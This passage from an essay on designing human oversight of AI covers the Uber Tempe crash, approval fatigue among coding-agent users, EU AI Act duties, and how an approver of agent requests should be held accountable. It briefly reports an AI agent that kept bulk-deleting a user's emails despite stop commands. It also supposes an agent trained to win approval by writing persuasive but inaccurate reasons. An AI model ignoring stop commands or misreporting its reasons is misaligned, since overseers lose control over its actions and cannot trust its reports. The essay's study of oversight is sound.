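In the Uber crash mentioned earlier, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat alone behind the wheel. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents. Vasquez had to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

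The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

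Uber reduced the car's needless interventions by relying on the driver to catch the hazards it missed. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Vasquez got no alert during that second. By the end of it, the car couldn't avoid Herzberg within its braking limit, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference.

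While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where the NTSB says she had put a phone that was streaming a television show. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds. Her lawyers disputed this, saying that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Either way, she looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time.

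About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could evidently respond quickly to an alarm, but in the fatal failure she had to notice a danger before any alarm sounded.

### Staffing, monitoring and blame

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording simpler and the change let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB thought the second person had provided another chance to spot hazards and had reminded the driver of her responsibilities. Uber's pairs also had different main tasks, unlike the pairs in the chemical-plant experiment, who loafed when they monitored the same chambers.

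A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

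The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), argues more generally for looking beyond the operator, because accidents arise from a combination of causes that often can't be traced to a single failure. The two views are compatible here, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, but Uber's decisions made it more likely that the driver would be distracted.

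Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber and referred Vasquez to the police for further investigation (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, because without a second employee in the car it was only a matter of time before something like this happened.

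Vasquez had reasons to pay attention before the crash. She was the only person in the car, Uber could dismiss drivers for using a phone, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch videos. But penalties do little to change people's behavior if they don't expect to face them. Vasquez could look away for 26.5 seconds without anyone objecting, and a serious accident must have seemed unlikely. Cymek's experiments left open whether being the only monitor is enough to keep someone attentive when nobody examines her work. It wasn't enough in this case, and Vasquez's conviction five years later came too late to prevent Herzberg's death.

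The crash counts against the idea that a company can leave an overseer alone with a dull task, neglect to check on her, and rely on fear of blame to keep her alert. One crash can't show that blame never works, though. Other drivers may have left their phones alone because they feared dismissal, and accident investigators don't study uneventful shifts. When Uber resumed testing, it made three changes that Vasquez could not have made herself. It put a second person back in the car, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, and installed a camera that alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

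### Physicians who expect to answer for AI

Professionals tell interviewers how they protect themselves from blame. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed ten physicians a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drug doses. They asked what mistakes the system and the physicians using it might make, wording the questions broadly to avoid steering anyone towards legal risk.

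Several physicians described defensive habits. One said responsibility for a prescription was "100% on me" and felt much more comfortable prescribing after talking to the patient's specialist or recording that they had read the specialist's notes. Three were unsure how an AI system would affect such habits. Another worry was that a record of rejecting the system's advice could count against a physician in a lawsuit.

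Most of the ten participants said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Yet eight also listed automatically accepting its recommendations among the mistakes physicians were likely to make. One said it would be tempting not to have to think when the hospital was busy. The same physician might therefore dismiss the AI's advice because of liability when the hospital is quiet and accept it without reading it when the workload is heavy.

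The physicians may also have misjudged their legal position. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI finding than on one who had worked without AI, so disregarding the system isn't obviously the safe choice. But nine of the ten physicians said they would consult the AI only after reviewing the patient's information and checking their own thinking, which is close to the order that the jurors treated more leniently. Overseers respond to the blame they expect, so a company that wants to predict their behaviour needs to ask them what they think would happen to them.

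The physicians were discussing an imaginary system, so the interviews can't show whether they would actually ignore its advice, or how often they would be right to ignore it.

### Workers who explain or defend AI decisions

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who already used AI in their jobs: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The healthcare workers still made the final decisions and were accountable for them. In finance, software approved or denied loans, and bank employees had to explain the decisions to customers. One employee said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it".

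A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He had to tell the other that he didn't know why. Two other employees had seen the system turn down people whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and they had few ways to add that information. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", which resembles a moral crumple zone. Because the software left these employees nothing to decide, they could not be too strict or too lenient.

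In management, people could depart from the AI's output, but they had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said his team usually followed the recommendation and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Choosing something else, he said, "feels like the decision that needs defending". The approver's situation is the reverse, because she has to defend her approvals but not her refusals.

A larger field study, which lasted several years and covered banking, recruitment and biotechnology, seems to have found something similar. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that summarises the study, reports that a duty to explain AI decisions could turn into pressure to accept them. This tended to happen where workers couldn't keep learning from the people they explained the decisions to.

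Two crew members at a chain said someone visited to check whether staff were following the AI scheduling system. One said they followed it for a while after the nagging, then went back to doing what they preferred. So inspection can change behaviour only briefly if people don't accept the reason for it.

Lee and colleagues chose these industries because AI had a different role in each, so they can't separate the effect of AI's role from that of the industry. They also didn't count how often anyone overrode a system, and none of the 16 interviewees was guarding a restricted AI system. The interviews do show that being "accountable for the AI" can mean quite different things, and that some kinds of accountability encourage people to give in to the AI.

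### What users of a coding agent approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closer to the billing agent. It has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

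An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people are careless. If 20 of 1,000 requests would do harm, as in the billing example, a perfect approver would approve 98 per cent. Suppose two people each refuse 30 of the 1,000 requests, so both approve 97 per cent. One stops all 20 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, while the other refuses 30 at random and stops an average of 0.6 harmful ones.

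Anthropic published the 97 per cent figure while explaining why it now lets the agent proceed without asking each time. It reports that this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company benefits if customers agree, since it also says that business users of the mode complete more work. An independent comparison of how many harmful actions each arrangement lets through would therefore be useful, though the company's interest is no reason to doubt the 97 per cent figure.

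Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people change how they oversee an AI agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action about 20 per cent of the time, and very experienced users do so over 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. With experience, users seem to move from checking every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong.

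This change could mean better oversight, worse oversight or mostly a different method. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has less need to interrupt. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to their preferences. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it before they become experienced. An interruption might correct a harmless misunderstanding rather than prevent damage.

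Counting approvals or interruptions also misses the kind of gradual harm that Baum and colleagues describe. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that a record could list 47 approvals without showing what they led to. Huang also describes a researcher at Meta whose AI agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She sent several commands to stop, but it continued until she shut down the process by hand. Someone counting the interruptions in a log might consider her a vigilant overseer, although those commands had no effect.

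### Approving or refusing without looking

Overseers who approve requests almost automatically and those who rigidly refuse them fail in opposite ways, but both have stopped telling requests apart, so their d′ is close to zero. The earlier model shows how the same person can develop either habit.

This example uses a request with a 0.1 per cent risk of harm and again counts the effort of reading the log as a loss of 1. The table shows which choice gives the approver the lowest expected loss.

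| Her loss from a miss | If a needless refusal costs her 5 | If a needless refusal costs her 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Approve unread | Approve unread |
| 600 | Approve unread | Refuse unread |
| 2,000 | Read the log | Refuse unread |

When the loss is 100, the reviewer approves without reading even if she bears all the blame, because a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of only 0.1. Harsher blame leads her to read only if she also loses something by refusing. Otherwise, she goes straight from approving everything unread to refusing everything unread.

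Approvers are less likely to read requests when their workload is heavy. If a long queue tripled the effort of reading, the approver who stood to lose 2,000 from a miss and 5 from a needless refusal would go back to approving requests without reading them. Such queues are plausible. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent asked for permission every two minutes, a user would get 600 requests a week, and thinking about each for one minute would take 10 of those 20 hours.

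When failures are rare, people may also underestimate the risk, because they judge it partly from experience. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Even if one trip in 1,000 had involved a silent and potentially fatal failure, a driver would have had a 93 per cent chance of completing 73 trips without one. Fear of blame can't correct this, since a person who thinks there is almost no chance of harm will expect almost no blame. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, which is consistent with the automation bias experiments.

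### When an answerable overseer becomes too strict or too lax

The economic models predicted that the approver would refuse too much, but Vasquez, the recruiting team and the users of Claude Code were more inclined to let the AI carry on. They also worked under different conditions from the approver, as a comparison with two of the professions described earlier shows.

| People | Cost to them of the cautious choice | What others notice | What they did |
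|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in Tempe | Constant attention, and a report after each takeover | Takeovers, but rarely inattention | Intervened too late |
| Recruiting team | Explaining the disagreement to colleagues | Departures from the AI's advice | Usually followed the AI |
| Claude Code users | Their own work has to wait | Depends on the workplace | Approved 97% of requests |
| American doctors whose patients can sue | Very little | Missed illnesses | Ordered more tests, without measurable benefit |
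| English councils after the Baby P case | Court fees, staff time and the child's care | Missed cases | Made more applications, most of them apparently overdue |

Whose work a refusal delays seems to matter most. A programmer who blocks a coding agent delays her own project, while the approver mostly delays somebody else's. The programmers' 97 per cent would therefore be a misleading forecast for the approver.

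Overseers may intervene more or less depending on which of their mistakes others can see. Uber told its drivers to report each takeover to a supervisor, and expected them to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent. Supervisors could therefore easily see a needless takeover, but inattention went unnoticed until someone died. There is no evidence that this made Vasquez reluctant to intervene, but an overseer in that position has more reason than the approver to leave the system alone.

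A high volume of requests makes people rely on whichever answer is easiest to give without reading. That is usually "approve" for a programmer, but it might be "refuse" for an approver who had just received the manager's warning. Volume alone therefore doesn't favour wrong approvals over wrong refusals.

The comparison of bankers and social workers suggested that the power to change the system also matters. An approver who could narrow the agent's permissions would have a way to reduce the risk other than refusing requests.

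These conditions can also change while the same person does the job. The approver might refuse too much in the weeks after her manager's warning. As months passed without an incident and complaints about delays mounted, she might relax until she was approving requests without reading them. After a failure, she might become strict again. A company that assessed her only once could misjudge her.

The evidence from AI workplaces doesn't refute the prediction that overseers will be too strict, because none of these people both strongly feared blame for misses and could refuse with almost no downside for themselves. Overly strict overseers are also less likely to be noticed than a driver involved in a fatal crash.

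### The missing records

None of these sources compares refusal rates under different accountability rules, which is what testing the prediction would require. A developer can record every approval and refusal but usually doesn't know whom the user's employer would blame, while the employer knows this but may never look at the approvals. A study would have to combine the developer's records with the employer's accountability rules, and also record how long each person spent on a request, what they opened and how many other requests were waiting.

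Refusal rates alone can't show whether overseers are better at detecting problems or just refuse more readily. To tell the difference, independent reviewers would need to judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without knowing the overseer's decision or the accountability rule. Refused requests would be harder to judge because nobody would have seen what the agent did next.

A large company could collect this information by introducing sole accountability in some teams a few months before others. If requests were independent, about 5,300 in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 3 to 4 per cent. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, so the study would need many overseers as well as many requests. It would also need to run long enough to show whether any extra care or strictness lasted after the warning became routine.

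## How to design the oversight role

A company appointing an approver now has to use existing evidence to decide what she should answer for, because it can't wait for a field study. For some AI systems, the law already determines part of that decision.

### The EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The billing agent probably isn't one of them, but the rules are a useful starting point for the approver's job. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier of a high-risk system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

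- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

The stop button should leave the system in a safe state. If halting the billing agent in the middle of a repair would leave only half the customer records changed, the approver has a good reason not to press it.

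When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives other duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and report serious incidents. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates certain risks. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable or requires the deployer to rely on a single person.

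An amending regulation (EUR-Lex) postpones these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

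A company could meet the letter of these rules without having an effective overseer. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that the Act requires a capability, while regulators can mostly observe procedure, such as whether someone held the post and attended the training. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

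### Green's objection, and a reply

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight that such policies expect of them, and that the policies shift responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it. He thinks this shift would do harm even if the staff were good at catching errors.

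In one example, police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The vendors blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Suppose, with an error rate like that, a careful officer checks 100 matches, recognises all four correct ones and catches 90 per cent of the 96 wrong ones. She would still confirm about ten wrong matches, roughly 70 per cent of all those she confirms. Under the two-person rule, a second officer who was equally good and fully independent would cut this to about 19 per cent. When that many errors remain, Green's conclusion that the people who chose the system should answer for it is hard to dispute.

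Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept much of his diagnosis, and they didn't write their framework as a rebuttal. They agree that oversight is sometimes impossible, and that bad designs give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. But they treat oversight as one layer of risk management and divide it among several people. The Act also leaves duties with suppliers and deployers. Green's objection therefore applies most to an organisation that appoints an overseer and neglects the rest of its risk management.

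His pessimism about human ability may also apply less to the approver. Many of the studies he relies on involve algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and he notes that checking a prediction can be harder than making one. The approver can often check a fact instead, such as whether the deletion command covers disputed invoices, and may be able to find the answer in the log.

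Green wants government agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. A private company could at least do the first part. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of how well oversight works. Measuring the approver's oversight could be fairly cheap. The company could slip harmful test requests into her queue that do nothing if approved. With about 50 test requests before a change to her role and 50 after, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in her catch rate from 60 to 85 per cent.

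### Authority and time to match the accountability

If the approver fails such a test, her working conditions may be the cause. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. The manager who tells her "Any harm will be yours" ignores this principle.

If reading a full log takes ten minutes, reading the logs for all 1,000 of the month's requests would take 167 hours, which is more than a full-time job. Reading only the 100 riskier ones would take 17 hours. In the earlier figures, the other 900 requests each carry a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, so together they cause 0.9 failures a month and cost the company 90. Reading their logs would cost 900, at 1 per log. The company should let those requests through and say in writing that the approver doesn't answer for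 them. Whoever decided which requests count as low-risk should answer for that decision.

People given too much to check may try to check all of it instead of choosing a sensible sample. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants asked for a clear description of their role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. These preferences come from a short exercise, and the workshops didn't test whether meeting them would help overseers catch more errors.

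The approver's authority should include the right to refuse without being overruled by the head of sales, and some control over the agent's permissions. The safety driver in Tempe lacked that kind of power. However, an approver with more authority can do more damage when she is wrong, for example by halting all invoicing for a day over a harmless repair.

### Judging how she decided

Evidence from the forecasting tournament supports judging the approver on her reasoning as well as her results, especially because most of her decisions never produce an outcome that indicates whether she decided well.

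The approver could record her own view of a request before she reads the agent's reason for it. Green cites research in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it.

Some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval when staff override an algorithm, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate these requirements. A company should be careful about copying them. If the approver had to write a note only when she refused, she would have an incentive to approve, like the recruiters who had to defend any departure from the AI's advice. Requiring a note only when she approved would push her towards refusing. Requiring the same short note for both decisions avoids this problem.

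At two minutes each, notes on the 100 riskier requests would take a little over three hours a month. The bigger problem is that notes can turn into stock phrases. Each month, someone who understands the system should therefore compare a few randomly chosen notes with the logs, instead of counting how many the overseer has filled in.

### Counting needless refusals

In the economic model, the approver is too strict because she isn't held accountable for most of the harm that her needless refusals do. The most direct remedy is to count those refusals. An engineer could run a sample of the refused actions on a copy of the database to see what they would have done. Some actions, such as emailing customers, are hard to test this way, so a reviewer would have to judge them from the log.

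If the company examines one refusal in ten and wants each needless refusal to count for 5 on average, it has to count each one it finds as 50. That would seem absurdly harsh to an overseer who has blocked one harmless repair. It would be fairer to use the sample to estimate her total number of needless refusals, then count each as 5.

The company also mustn't treat every needless refusal as a mistake. If a request has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, refusing it unread does less harm on average than approving it unread, even though four in five such refusals will be needless. The overseer's written reasons help the company distinguish these refusals from those she made only to protect herself.

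The evidence for this remedy is indirect and comes mainly from comparing the English councils, which had to pay for their caution, with the American doctors, who didn't. The company could also overcorrect. If it counted a needless refusal as 30 instead of 5, her threshold would rise to 30/130, or 23 per cent. With no time to read the logs, she would approve even requests with a 20 per cent risk.

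### Appeals against refusals

When the approver refuses a department's request, the department usually knows more than she does about the harm a delay would cause. An appeal lets the department supply information she lacked, such as proof that nobody still disputes the invoices. Appeals also help the company find some needless refusals without an audit.

But people appeal against refusals, not against approvals that will corrupt records unnoticed, so appeals alone could make the approver too lenient, like the regulators in Leaver's model. A company that introduces appeals should therefore also examine a sample of approvals, and should count failed appeals in the approver's favour.

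Who hears an appeal matters as much as the right to make one. A head of sales would overturn the approver's refusals whenever they became inconvenient. An engineer who reads the log and has no sales target would be a better choice. Whoever overturns a refusal should be accountable for what follows, because the approver should not be blamed for an action she tried to stop. Appeals take up the reviewer's time and delay urgent work. The argument for appeals rests on economic models rather than trials with people who oversee AI.

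### Two people, each with her own record

For the most dangerous requests, the company may want two approvers. The experiments on shared monitoring suggest that each approver should know that someone will look at her individual results, and that neither should see the other's verdict before deciding. The two-person rule for biometric identification similarly requires separate verification.

American airlines have longer experience of dividing a decision between named people. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the captain and the dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. According to eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, both must sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight will be safe. The dispatcher can ask someone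 else to sign for a particular flight but can't hand over the authority to dispatch. If either later thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or replan it.

A company could use the same combination for deletions from the live customer database. Two named people would have to agree before a deletion went ahead, and either could stop it. They should also know different things, just as the captain knows the aircraft and crew while the dispatcher follows the weather and the rest of the network. An approver might pair well with someone from accounts who knows which invoices customers still dispute.

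The airline remains responsible for operational control, so joint responsibility doesn't excuse the employer. It doesn't remove commercial pressure either. According to FAA guidance, accident investigators wanted airlines to stop suggesting that crews continue a flight to keep to the schedule. These rules don't show how much of aviation's safety comes from the second signature.

We can use the earlier figures to roughly estimate how much a second approver would help. Before the manager's warning, the approver missed 8 of 20 harmful requests and refused 40 of 980 harmless ones.

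| | Misses | Needless refusals | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 8 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Two independent approvers, either of whom can refuse | 3.2 | 78 | 710 |

The second approver saves 290 a month, so she isn't worth having if she spends 1,000 on reading every log. She could be worth having if she reads only the most dangerous logs. The 290 saving is the best case, and it would be smaller if either approver relaxed or if both made the same mistakes.

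### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

The approver is more likely to admit a near miss if reporting it protects her from punishment, as Denmark's experience with air traffic controllers suggests.

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) proposes requiring organisations that use AI to report major failures, and even near misses, to a central database so that companies can learn from one another's incidents. But a legal duty on the company doesn't help if the approver is afraid to tell her manager. She should be able to report to someone who has no part in assessing her, such as the engineer who maintains the log.

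Protecting an overseer who reports her own misses conflicts with measuring her errors. If a reported miss never counted against her, she could report every miss and keep a perfect record. Denmark's immunity for people who report their mistakes has exceptions, and the company could likewise protect reports of near misses and honest confusion while still counting approvals that caused harm. It would be unable to discipline some people for carelessness they admit to, but that seems a small loss, since without the protection it would probably never have heard about most of it.

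### Developers and employers keep their share

Htin is mainly concerned that the law makes the human in the loop a "liability sponge" for faults that others could have prevented more cheaply. He uses the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

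Suppose the agent's summary screen hides deletion commands, so the approver misses one a month, at a cost of 100. She could prevent this by reading every log, which would cost 1,000 a month, or the developer could build a better screen for a one-time cost of 300. If the approver alone bears the loss, neither acts, because reading the logs would cost her ten times what it would save and the developer loses nothing by leaving the screen as it is. If the developer bears the loss, the savings from a better screen cover its cost in three months.

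Htin would presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. He would also hold deployers negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. Designing the job this way includes training the person on how the system fails, and the experiment on selecting job applicants also supports such training.

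This approach also has drawbacks. Developers may raise their prices or withhold useful features, and Htin himself rejects strict liability, under which they would pay regardless of fault, partly because it could discourage innovation. Developers can also come to treat a standard as another set of boxes to tick.

European law only partly helps the approver. Bauer reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. Under this directive, courts may presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. That should make it easier for injured people to sue the developer, but it doesn't stop the approver's manager from dismissing her.

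### The case for one named person

There is still good reason to name one person. If the agent starts corrupting records at eight in the evening, somebody has to know that stopping it is her job. Suppose the agent does 10 units of harm a minute and it takes 15 minutes to reach a colleague. Waiting for a second opinion then allows 150 units of harm, as much as 30 needless refusals would cause. One person with clear authority can act at once, and she can't assume that somebody else is already dealing with it.

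Airlines divide authority according to whether there is time for two people to decide. The captain and dispatcher share the decision to release a flight, but once it is under way the captain is in command of the aircraft and crew.

A company can name one person to decide without making that person bear all the blame. The approver can have the final word on a request while the engineer answers for the log and the manager answers for the approver's workload. This division keeps most of the advantages of a single owner because free-riding happens when several people have the same duty, and here each has a different one. It does require the company to work out beforehand who controls what, which takes more effort than holding one person responsible for any harm.

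Dividing accountability between the approver and the engineer may lead to arguments after a failure, with the approver blaming the log and the engineer blaming the approver. Investigators will take longer than they would if one person were already held responsible, but they are more likely to find a fault that someone can fix.

### The approver's new role

The software company could replace the manager's warning with a division of duties like this one.

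| Person | Decides | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Whether riskier requests go ahead, and when to halt the agent | Her reasons, and her record on both kinds of error |
| Second approver | Whether deletions from the live database go ahead | Her own separately recorded judgement |
| Engineer | The agent's permissions, and what the log displays | Dangers that the permissions allowed or the log concealed |
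| Manager | Staffing, targets and the number of requests per person | Overload, and pressure to approve |
| Developer | How the agent works | Faults that it could reasonably have prevented |

The approver's incentives change most when the company counts a needless refusal against her in full proportion to the harm it does. If each one counts as 5 instead of 0.5, her threshold rises from 0.5 per cent to 4.8 per cent, matching the company's own. The next table applies this change to the 1,000 requests from the economic model, without the second approver.

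| Approver's situation | Logs read | Expected misses | Expected needless refusals | Cost to the company, including reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needless refusal costs her 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 94.4 | 562 |
| It costs her 5, but she has no time to read | 0 | 2.5 | 16 | 330 |
| It costs her 5, and she has time to read | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 190 |

With the new count alone, expected misses nearly triple, from 0.9 to 2.5 a month, although the company is 232 better off. A manager looking only at incidents would think the change had failed and would probably bring back the old warning. The company has to explain this trade-off beforehand and judge the role by its total cost.

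If the logs contain enough information to decide each request, giving the overseer time to read them brings misses back down to 0.9 and eliminates needless refusals. Reading the 100 riskier logs is now worth the effort to her, and she approves the 900 safest requests without reading their logs, as the company would want.

These penalties needn't be severe. If the company cut both to a tenth, to 10 for a miss and 0.5 for a needless refusal, her threshold would still be 4.8 per cent. Reading would be worth only 0.2 to her on the requests with a 2 per cent risk, so she would skip it if the effort still counted as 1. But much of that effort is time taken from other work. If the company sets aside hours for reading and gives her a log that is easy to follow, the effort might fall below 0.2, and a mild penalty would be enough. Since harsh penalties have other drawbacks, such as silence about near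 misses, paying for her time looks like the better way to get the logs read.

### Uncertain risks

The new threshold works only if the approver can tell a 2 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one, and she learns to do this slowly from experience. If a type of request had a 6 per cent risk, 50 approvals would have a 19 per cent chance of producing no more than one failure. She could easily conclude that the risk was 2 per cent and go on approving requests that she should refuse. By the time she had seen enough cases, the developer might have updated the agent and made her record out of date.

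Pooling the records of many approvers would help, as would Htin's database. But a new kind of request has no records to pool, so the approver has to guess. A fair assessment of her guess has to be based on what she could have known at the time.

### Rare catastrophes

For a request that could wipe out the customer database, at a cost of 10,000, the company's risk threshold is only 0.05 per cent. The company would need to see about 6,000 similar requests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below that threshold, so no approver can judge it by reading a log.

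The company has to make the catastrophe smaller or impossible, because better incentives don't solve this. A tested backup that the agent can't reach might reduce the loss from 10,000 to 100, which would bring the threshold back to 4.8 per cent. The company could also deny the agent permission to delete the database. Both decisions belong to the engineer and the manager. A backup doesn't help with harm that nobody can reverse, such as leaked customer data, so there the company has to choose between strictly limiting the agent and accepting a risk it can't measure.

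### Gaming the measures

Any count that affects the approver's assessment gives her a reason to improve the count instead of her decisions. She could keep her count of needless refusals low by repeatedly asking the agent for more detail until the department gave up. The company could count any request that waits more than a day as a refusal, but she might then leave difficult requests unopened until the end of the day and approve them in a hurry. She could also learn to recognise the test requests and read only those carefully.

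Others can game the measures too. A department might split a risky job into ten requests that each seem harmless, or appeal every refusal to wear the approver down. The manager might classify more requests as low-risk to clear the queue. An AI agent trained to get its requests approved could learn to write reasons that are persuasive but inaccurate. The approver would then look efficient while her decisions became less safe.

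An approver has a harder time gaming the measures if the company changes them from time to time and examines a few cases in depth. Low stakes make gaming less tempting, which is another reason to prefer mild penalties. But low stakes do less to motivate an approver who doesn't care about the work, so the company still has to choose someone who does.
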